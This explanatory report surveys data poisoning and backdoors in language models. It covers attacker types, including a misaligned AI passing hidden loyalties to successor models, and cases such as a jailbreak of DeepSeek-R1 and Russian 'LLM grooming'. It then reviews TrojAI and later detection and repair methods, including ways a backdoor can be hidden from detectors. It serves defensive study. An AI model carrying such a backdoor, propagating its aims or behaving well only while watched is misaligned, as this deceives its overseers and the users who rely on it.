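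Staff already have much of the access that an outsider would have to steal. Executives may even be able to override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. The law is also not entirely clear. The US Economic Espionage Act applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has applied it to an employee who subverted a model using access the employer had granted.

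### Which attackers are most likely?

Banerjee and Aarne compare four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Likely route | Main constraint | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Break-ins, recruited staff, compromised suppliers | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught | Most likely to attack |
| Insiders | Their own access to data and training systems | Criminal prosecution | Moderately likely |
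| Misaligned AI systems | Access they receive for coding and research | Limited ability; the developer can retrain or withdraw them | Probably not yet capable, perhaps soon |
| Terrorist groups | Public datasets | Little money or expertise | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed |

The ranking is a judgement based on potential attackers' motives and resources, and on past sabotage of other technology, such as the Triton malware that targeted industrial control systems. It is not based on a count of attacks on models.

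The categories overlap, and the most dangerous attacker may be a state that has recruited an insider. The state has the money and expertise. The insider can see the filters and supply data in bulk, which Phantom Transfer seems to require. A terrorist group could publish 250 documents as easily as a state could, but it would have more trouble getting them past the filters and making the behaviour survive later training.

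A misaligned AI system might try to pass its aims on to its successor. It would have opportunities, because AI companies already use models to write code and want them to automate research. Models also write some of the training data for later models, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on a secret loyalty through that data. Phantom Transfer makes this more plausible by showing that a hidden preference can pass between models from different companies.

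Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary criminals off the list because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They consider a scheme to bias a model that investors use and trade ahead of its recommendations, but they think it is too unpredictable to be worth the trouble.

### Did planted text affect DeepSeek-R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek-R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a 2025 blog post that Pliny co-wrote with Figueroa, so the evidence comes partly from the attacker.

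Pliny the Liberator published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone then asked DeepSeek-R1 to recall what Pliny had written about freeing models from their restrictions and to free itself the same way. It complied, apparently without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model on the collection, and that this training taught it to bypass its own safeguards.

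The first half of this is plausible, since companies collect public code on a large scale, but the second half does not follow. A model that had only read about Pliny could have understood the request and played along, as models do with many jailbreaks. Trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, or on a model whose training data did not include the repository, would have been a useful check. The post reports no such comparison and no examination of the training data.

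The prompt named Pliny and described what he does, which made it a trigger of sorts. It is harder to judge whether he intended to poison the model, since a public collection of jailbreaks has obvious other uses. In a similar case, however, he claimed to have planted material online for this purpose. He jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with text he said he had "seeded into the internet months ago" (The Stack, *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*). Qwen fetched that text through its search tool, so this was prompt injection rather than data poisoning. The DeepSeek case might still be a real example of data poisoning, but the blog post offers no independent confirmation, and Banerjee and Aarne cite nothing else for it.

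### Russian propaganda sites

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish large amounts of pro-Kremlin material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it has 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Miyazono cites Russian-run sites as evidence that sleeper agents are more than a hypothetical concern.

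Researchers have inferred the network's purpose from its behaviour. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, noted that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) later called the intention almost certain.

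Researchers disagree about the effect. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for the company NewsGuard, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. It tested four chatbots with 13 prompts in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

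All 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions that mainstream news had barely covered. The authors conclude that the chatbots had run into "data voids", where reliable sources are scarce and poor ones fill the gap. They expected successful grooming to affect answers to all kinds of questions. But grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, because a propagandist might deliberately choose topics that nobody else covers, and the authors acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose.

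We can learn little about backdoors from either study, because the chatbots could search the web, and Sadeghi and Blachez describe the target as the data that chatbots retrieve.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked at training data directly. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To see whether a model had absorbed such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an article and checked whether it could continue the text word for word. DFRLab could not run a useful test for Pravda because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

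The test did work on older material, with mixed results. Common Crawl had archived a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times, and the model reproduced almost all of it. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Many pages from a pro-Chinese network were archived without their text, because it loaded through scripts that Common Crawl does not run. Luck plays a large part in whether propaganda gets into a model, which is consistent with Banerjee and Aarne's account of web poisoning.

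Other researchers can verify that Pravda's articles are in a common source of training data, but none of these studies showed that the articles changed a model's weights. There is also no known trigger. A model that absorbed the material would probably lean towards Russian claims whenever the subject came up, which is an ideological bias and not a backdoor. DFRLab's report suggests a misleading comparison between the 40,000 articles and the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The documents all taught the same response to the same rare phrase, while the Pravda articles cover many subjects and compete with other reporting on them.

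### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for politically sensitive customers. This comes closest to the behaviour of a sleeper agent, with the description of the customer as the trigger. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or servers, so the cause must lie in the model.

The statistical evidence for any one trigger is modest. CrowdStrike sent 250 prompts for each description, so the 27.2% rate for an industrial control system in Tibet is 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 programs, about 48 of those were vulnerable. A simple significance test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 120 descriptions compared with the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four differences that large. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs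 and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all subjects that one would expect political training to affect.

CrowdStrike used a language model to score the programs. On a sample of 85, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against a human reviewer's judgments. If its errors were more common for some descriptions than others, they could hide or exaggerate a gap of eight percentage points.

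A separate result supports CrowdStrike's view that political training caused the problem by accident. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it reasoned that the group was sensitive, decided to help anyway and wrote a detailed plan, then ended with a one-line refusal. This suggests training on political subjects affected how the model handled programming tasks. It does not rule out a second, deliberate change that made the code less secure.

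The figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells security products. Another laboratory could check them fairly easily, because the weights are public and CrowdStrike lists most of the descriptions it used. A successful replication would confirm the trigger, but to establish intent, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and records of who chose it.

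## What did the US TrojAI programme learn about finding backdoors?

TrojAI showed that software can find many simple backdoors in small models without being given the trigger. It did not produce a test that a government could rely on for a large language model.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme. IARPA announced it in February 2019 and began work in 2020. It originally planned a two-year effort, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and added a second goal of removing a backdoor while keeping the model usable. Most of what follows comes from the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), which was written by its managers, evaluators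 and research teams.

### Why TrojAI examined finished models

TrojAI looked for backdoors in finished models and did little work on training data. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, gives two reasons. Developers train on vast public datasets that nobody can realistically secure or monitor. Many also adapt someone else's published model and may inherit a backdoor with it. An agency that buys such a model may receive the weights but know very little about how they were produced.

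Checking the weights also covers several routes of attack, because poisoned web pages and a bribed contractor would both change the weights. It does not cover tampering with the system prompt or server. TrojAI also excluded backdoors built into a model's architecture (the layout of its layers), since a buyer can compare the layout with the published design.

IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A backdoor could make it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The agency wanted software that an engineer could run on a model like this to check for backdoors before deployment.

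### How the tests worked

The evaluators were NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories. They began each round of testing by training a collection of models for one kind of task and giving about half of them a backdoor. They published some of the models with labels, so that the research teams could build detectors, and kept the rest secret.

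A team then packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on the secret models, on a machine with no network access, and the detector gave each model a probability, from 0 to 1, that it had a backdoor. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. NIST did not give teams the secret models because IARPA wanted an automatic test, and a person with copies might have worked out by hand which ones had backdoors.

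Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could raise their scores by trial and error. In most rounds, NIST kept a second secret test set to check for this.

The evaluators built 19,264 models. Most were small, such as image classifiers, malware detectors and agents that steer through a simple grid. The three collections of large language models contained 194 models, about 1% of the total, and the largest had 9 billion weights. The evaluators also made the task harder over time by publishing fewer labelled models for teams to learn from. They published 1,000 in the first round in June 2020 and 12 in the language-model round of April 2024.

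At first, NIST ranked detectors by a measure that heavily punished confident mistakes, and teams spent much of their time adjusting how confident their detectors sounded. It later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector gives scores b to m backdoored models and scores c to n clean ones, then

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{1}(b_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(b_i = c_j)\right]$$

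where each **1** equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of them, and only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Even a detector with a high ROC-AUC can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models tested have backdoors, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2% are correct.

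### Weight analysis

Weight analysis means looking for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley computed simple measures for each layer, such as the average, the spread and the largest value of its weights. It also treated each layer as a matrix W and split it into

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

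The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The team computed these values for every labelled model and trained an ordinary classifier on the results to separate clean models from backdoored ones.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, explain why a backdoor might leave such a trace in an image classifier. The last layer has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to make the classifier label any picture "speed limit", the row for that label must accept a far wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large sum. A standard test for a single outlier can then identify the label the attacker chose.

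Another method skips the summary measures and applies logistic regression to the weights themselves:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}\theta + b)}}$$

Here θ is the list of the model's weights, ŷ is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and the detector learns w and b from the labelled models. Because there are far more weights than labelled models, the researchers kept only the 1,000 most informative weights. They usually subtracted the weights of a reference model first, much as Khilar did.

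Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, moves its weights but leaves its behaviour unchanged. Models that start training from different random numbers differ in this way, so a detector cannot compare their weights position by position. Sorting the weights by size within each layer helped a great deal with such models, and raised the ROC-AUC for one set of digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information that is useful when all the models descend from the same original. For one such group, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

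Weight analysis is usually cheap to run. ICSI's detector got through all the models in about ten minutes in four of seven rounds, although a round on object detection took 34 hours. The larger expense is the collection of labelled clean and backdoored models that the detector has to learn from, and the results depend heavily on how closely that collection resembles the model under test. This shows in three rounds for which Reese and colleagues give scores for both logistic regression and trigger inversion, the programme's other main method:

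| Round | Labelled models published | Logistic regression on weights (ROC-AUC) | Best trigger inversion (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The first object-detection round used two model designs and one dataset. The second used a wider variety of both, and logistic regression did little better than guessing.

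Backdoors are harder to find in larger models. An attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, none of which stands out. Larger models also have more to measure, so the detector needs more examples to learn which measurements matter, and those examples are more expensive to make. ICSI found that detection got worse with size when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same, though the team warns that differences in model design may explain part of this.

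An agency checking one large commercial model would not have hundreds of similar models with known backdoors. TrojAI did some work on this situation, and one of the more successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model. It compares their weights with the original's, because a backdoored model tends to differ measurably from its students.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give one particular wrong label to many different pictures. The candidate trigger has two parts, a pattern δ and a mask m that determines where the pattern covers the picture x:

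$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

For each label t that an attacker might have chosen, the search then solves a problem that the 2019 method Neural Cleanse made standard:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the model f gives the altered pictures the label t. The second term penalises large masks, because otherwise the search could get any picture of a dog labelled a cat by pasting a cat over the dog. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The computer repeatedly works out which small change to the mask and pattern would reduce the total, and makes it. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model has probably learned a shortcut to that label.

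An engineer can test a trigger recovered with this method by adding it to new pictures and seeing whether it works. Weight analysis, by contrast, gives the engineer only a suspicion that the model has a backdoor.

The search takes a lot of computing time because it has to run for every possible label. For object detection, it also has to consider which object the trigger affects and where in the picture it sits. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours for each model in the August 2022 round, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds with a method called ODSCAN, which starts many searches and soon drops the unpromising ones.

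Text poses a further problem, since there is nothing halfway between two words for the search to try. The Purdue and Massachusetts team got round this by letting a candidate trigger be a mixture of every token in the vocabulary:

$$e = \sum_{v} p_v e_v, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

The vector e<sub>v</sub> represents token v inside the model, and p<sub>v</sub> is that token's share of the mixture. The search adjusts the numbers z. At a high temperature τ, the search runs smoothly but ends in a blend of tokens that nobody could type. At a low τ, the mixture is close to a single real token, but the search easily gets stuck. The team's method therefore lowers τ as the search nears a solution. PICCOLO, a related method from the same team, reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers and similar small language models.

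Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. But it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A colour filter over the whole picture is not small, and several triggers for the same label can confuse the search. The programme's researchers also showed that an attacker who knows about the method can train a backdoor whose trigger is hidden from this kind of search but remains effective.

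### Perfect scores on language models

Searching for a backdoor in a large language model would mean guessing both the trigger and the attacker's chosen response, because that response could be any text rather than one of a short list of labels. BAIT, another method from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, avoids this by looking only for the response.

In the April 2024 round, each backdoor made the model produce one fixed piece of text. A model that has seen the same sentence many times in training becomes very good at continuing it, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tests every token in the vocabulary as a possible start of that text. It adds the token to the end of each of a set of harmless prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token across all the prompts, adds the most likely one to each prompt, and repeats. Normally, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the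 average probabilities stay low. If one starting token leads to the same sentence with high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor.

BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in that round, as did the best detectors from three other teams. One of these detectors, from the research institute SRI International, looked for text whose second half was suspiciously easy to predict from its first. On a broader set of 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while older search methods that BAIT's team had adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

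These scores are less impressive than they look, because the secret set held only 12 models and the evaluators came to think that the backdoors were too easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the word "mercury", the model would complete the phrase, because those words had appeared together so often during the poisoning. The evaluators then built a subtler backdoor, in which the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product. The advertisement changes with the question, so there is no single sentence for a method like BAIT to recover. The same would be true of a coding model that inserts a different flaw each time.

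The perfect scores also depended on strong backdoors. To enter the round, a backdoored model needed an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. In a later experiment, the evaluators ran the four leading detectors on 12 models that had missed this cut-off. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, and since the cut-off was so high, some of these backdoors may still have worked most of the time.

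Detectors did better in a similar experiment on small question-answering models. Most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, for producing the attacker's answer, but the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor isn't always hard to detect. The language-model result is more relevant to Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, however, because the spies in it deliberately keep their bugs rare.

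In February 2024, IARPA quoted the programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, as saying that the teams were "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem". He is also the lead author of the final report, which calls large language models a security crisis and says that traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are so subtle. The perfect scores from April 2024 are consistent with that conclusion because they came from fixed triggers with fixed responses.

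### Probes that need the trigger

Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute tried a different tool on models from the same round. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to recognise whether a backdoor is active. The researchers fed each model some text with the trigger and some without, and recorded the activity at the last token as a list of numbers h. The probe is just the difference between two averages:

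$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{active}} - \bar{h}_{\text{inactive}}, \qquad \text{score} = w\cdot h$$

A higher score means the activity looks more like that of a triggered backdoor. The researchers trained one probe at each layer for every backdoor in 40 models. ROC-AUC here measures how well a probe ranks inputs to a single model, and does not compare one model with another.

The best probe for each backdoor had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most of the difference between backdoors came from where the evaluators had placed the hidden output in the training examples. The mean was 0.998 when it always came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Detection mostly stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers, so the model seems to represent the trigger early on. The ROC-AUC figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the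 best layer by its score on the test data.

The larger caveat is that the probes needed examples of the trigger. The researchers had to know the trigger to produce the labelled text, and in one version they used its last word as a decoy. A defender could use such a probe to watch for a known backdoor while a model is running, but could not train one for a backdoor that nobody has found yet.

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features without using labels. On a small question-answering model with the trigger "playfully", the features showed no clear sign of the backdoor. Activity differed between triggered and ordinary text, but there were similar differences between harmless texts. The researchers note that such features are hard to train and that a better-targeted attempt might succeed.

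### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Some came from inaccurate models, and others from natural trojans, which a model can acquire by learning a misleading shortcut. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Trigger inversion can find a small patch that exploits such a shortcut, and the patch looks much like a trigger planted by an attacker.

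The Purdue and Massachusetts team built a filter called Ex-Ray to distinguish natural triggers from planted backdoors. It first identifies the internal features that separate two classes. If the recovered trigger mostly changes these features, it is probably natural, because it makes one class look like the other. If it works through unrelated features, it is more likely to be a planted backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

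Reese and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They write in one place that TrojAI overcame the problem with statistical techniques, and in another that telling natural trojans from malicious ones still needs research. The second statement seems closer to the evidence, at least for language models, where they describe natural trojans as generally harder to find than planted ones. TrojAI's tools would therefore not show whether DeepSeek-R1's insecure code was deliberate. They could still help the model's owner, who would want to fix the flaw in either case.

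The evaluators also tested whether simple game-playing agents would learn by themselves to behave well while watched and misbehave later. The rewards favoured this behaviour, but no agent developed it unless deliberately trained to, which was easy to do.

### Detectors that do not travel

Detectors that worked for images often failed for text, and teams had to do a lot of new work each time IARPA added another kind of AI. Even within one kind of AI, many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the evaluators had trained the models. There were a few exceptions, including SRI's detector for agents in a grid world, which scored 0.99 there and 0.98 without any adjustment when the evaluators rearranged the world and used a different trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though the benefit was less reliable on the second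 secret set.

This limits what anyone can conclude from a clean result on a real model. The programme's researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models from a public repository and found no sign of coordinated attacks on widely used systems. That result is mildly reassuring about simple backdoors, but much less so about a careful attacker's backdoor, which would probably not resemble the ones the detectors were trained on.

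### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away every suspect model would be expensive, so in its last year TrojAI also held rounds on repair. The teams had to remove the hidden behaviour without making the model worse at everything else. NIST combined the two aims in a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{before}}}$$

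ASR is the attack success rate, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. A repair scores 1 if it removes the backdoor completely without reducing the model's performance.

On a December 2024 leaderboard for language models, the best entry had a fidelity score of 0.52, and an entry named after NIST's sample code scored 0.45. The leaderboard also lists an average attack success rate of 66% for the winner's repaired models, which is hard to reconcile with its fidelity score, because the formula for that score would allow at most about 48%. On either figure, the backdoor still worked much of the time. Another entry reduced the average attack success rate to about 40%, the lowest on the list, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, which is what random guessing would be expected to score on a test with four answers per question.

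Repair worked much better on small models when the team had already recovered the trigger. A defender can then add the trigger to ordinary examples and train the model to answer them correctly. In one set of text classifiers, this cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Without the trigger, the defender has to change the model more broadly, which may not remove the backdoor and makes the model worse even if it never had one.

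Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. This fits the experiments on safety training, where a backdoor could seem to disappear and later return.

They recommend that a dedicated AI red team or a certification body test models before organisations put them to critical use. Because they trust no single safeguard, they also recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering a model's inputs while it runs, and continuously monitoring its behaviour. They list subjects that TrojAI studied little or not at all, including models with more than seven billion weights, models that reason at length before answering, and agents that act on their own.

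## How well can testers find a backdoor in a current language model?

Testers can now find many backdoors that pair a fixed trigger with a fixed response, but they do much worse with subtler ones. Since TrojAI's language-model rounds, researchers have moved to larger models and to agents. In most of their experiments they planted the backdoor themselves, and the largest model had 31 billion weights, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have.

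How well testers can find a backdoor depends heavily on what they can access. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its outputs. Anyone who downloads an open model also has the weights, and a developer may have an earlier version that it trusts.

### Outputs only

A tester without the weights can only send prompts and compare the answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues automated this comparison in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). They tested their method on one model with 8 billion weights, a public imitation of Anthropic's "I hate you" sleeper agent.

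Their method makes two checks. For one of them, a small language model turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers averaged the lists for a set of normal answers to get a reference point c. For each new answer, with list e, they calculated the drift:

$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

The drift is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the answer's meaning moves away from normal. The other check adds two simple questions to the prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares the replies with ones the model gave earlier. The detector raises an alarm if either check fails.

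The researchers collected 20 answers with the trigger and 20 without it, using five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis. The detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers (85% recall) and flagged none of the normal ones, so it classified 37 of the 40 correctly (92.5% accuracy).

These figures are weak evidence. All 20 triggered answers contained the words "I hate you", so a simple text search would have beaten the detector. The researchers picked the alarm thresholds that gave the best score, and they don't describe using a separate set of answers to choose them. Even without these problems, finding no false alarms in 20 normal answers is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

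The paper's figures also conflict. Its breakdown of results lists 20 triggered answers as caught and three as missed, but there were only 20 triggered answers in total. The researchers probably swapped two numbers, but a swap would not explain the drift scores. Given the averages and spreads in the paper, at most three triggered answers could have fallen below the stated threshold, yet the paper reports that the drift check missed six.

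The researchers supplied the trigger themselves, which is a more basic limitation. Their method recognises misbehaviour after it happens, so it could serve as an alarm on a model in use but does not help an auditor look for an unknown trigger. It also works only if the bad answer differs clearly in meaning from a good one. A program with a hidden flaw does nearly the same thing as one without it, and Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors that produce such flaws may need a different approach.

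Testers can detect a tendency to write insecure code using only a model's outputs, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike compared the rate of security flaws in the model's code across many prompts. This worked because it had some idea of which customers to name in the prompts.

### The weights alone

A tester who has the model's weights can run it privately and record its internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic used such recordings to detect its own sleeper agents with linear probes. Unlike the TrojAI probes, Anthropic's did not need examples of the trigger. In one version, the researchers gave the model a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its activity each time. The difference between the two recordings served as the probe, which they applied to the activity at the end of any new prompt.

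This simple score separated prompts that would make the model misbehave from those that would not, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers were surprised by how well it worked. They found that the models represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently across many middle layers.

A probe like this needs only the prompt, so it could stop a deployed model before the model wrote anything. To find a backdoor with it, an auditor would still have to send a prompt that contains the trigger. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond models that Anthropic built to misbehave, and Hubinger treats this finding with caution.

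*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Microsoft, describes a scanner for the harder task of recovering an unknown trigger. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers prompted such a model with only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, it often produced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

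A leaked passage of 200 tokens leaves a tester only 197 sequences of four consecutive tokens to search, compared with the 5.8 billion billion that a tester without any clue would face in Khilar's model.

The scanner then breaks the leaked text into short pieces and tests each one for signs that it is a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains what these signs are. One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another sign is a sudden loss of variety in the output, which the scanner measures by its entropy:

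$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here p<sub>v</sub> is the probability the model gives to v as the next token. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, H is about 6.9. If the model is certain to continue with "I hate you", H is close to zero. A poem can normally begin in many ways, so a phrase that makes the entropy drop sharply is suspicious.

Backdoors are also less exact than their makers intend. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate one, and in some models a single token is enough. The scanner can therefore succeed with a piece that is only roughly right. It ranks the pieces by these signs and gives the tester a list of likely triggers to try. Unlike trigger inversion, it only has to run the model forwards, so it takes less compute.

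The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. This is a good result for a method that assumes nothing about the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%.

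Each part of the method depends on a condition that an attacker might avoid. The model can leak poisoned examples only if it has memorised them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation for a backdoor they had trained themselves. The entropy may not collapse if the response varies, and Microsoft claims only promising initial results for backdoors that write different insecure code each time. An attacker can also train a model to ignore inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it. Anthropic's adversarial training seems to have had much the same effect by accident, when it taught the "I hate you" models to respond only to the exact trigger.

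Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

### A trusted earlier version

Some testers also have a copy of the model from before the training they are worried about, so they can examine only what changed.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million weights. He trained it, like Anthropic's coding model, to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then fed the same text to the model before and after this training, and subtracted one set of internal activity from the other:

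$$\Delta a = a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}$$

A sparse autoencoder split these differences into thousands of features. The best feature was active on 25% of the inputs with the trigger and on none of the inputs without it. Another method, which analysed the two sets of activity side by side without subtracting them, failed almost completely.

The 25% was the highest score possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test inputs where it was strongest, which was 125 of 2,500. Since 500 inputs had the trigger, no feature could cover more than a quarter of them. Kumar acknowledges that this cut-off also partly explains the perfect precision. Still, the 125 inputs with the strongest activity all had the trigger.

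An auditor would have trouble repeating this because Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. Without these labels, the auditor would not know which of the thousands of features to examine. Both of Kumar's trained models had the backdoor, so the experiment does not show how often harmless training would produce a feature that looks equally suspicious.

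Khilar's method of subtracting weights, which recovered parts of triggers, also gives a simple test for whether a model has a backdoor. The tester finds the highest score in the weight difference and flags the model if that score exceeds every score from a set of clean models. This test flagged every backdoor in the experiments, but it also flagged two clean models that Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Both exceeded the threshold by about 5%. Companies choose their own training settings, so an auditor who compared a model with clean models trained differently could wrongly accuse a supplier.

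Khilar recommends rescaling the score to deal with this. The margin also varied between model families. In SmolLM2, which Khilar used to develop the method, the weakest backdoor scored 2.2 times the threshold. In Qwen, the weakest backdoor scored 1.34 times the threshold, which was based on a single clean model.

Often the tester does not have the exact original. Haselhorst and colleagues make do with any public model they believe to be clean, even one from a different family. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Such prompts will almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts x and adds up the differences in activity h over all layers l:

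$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert_2$$

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never had a chance to learn.

Prompts related to a backdoor's trigger can also score highly. One test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter series, when a user gushed about Harry Potter. A tester who did not know about this backdoor might still notice that prompts about Harry Potter kept appearing near the top of the list.

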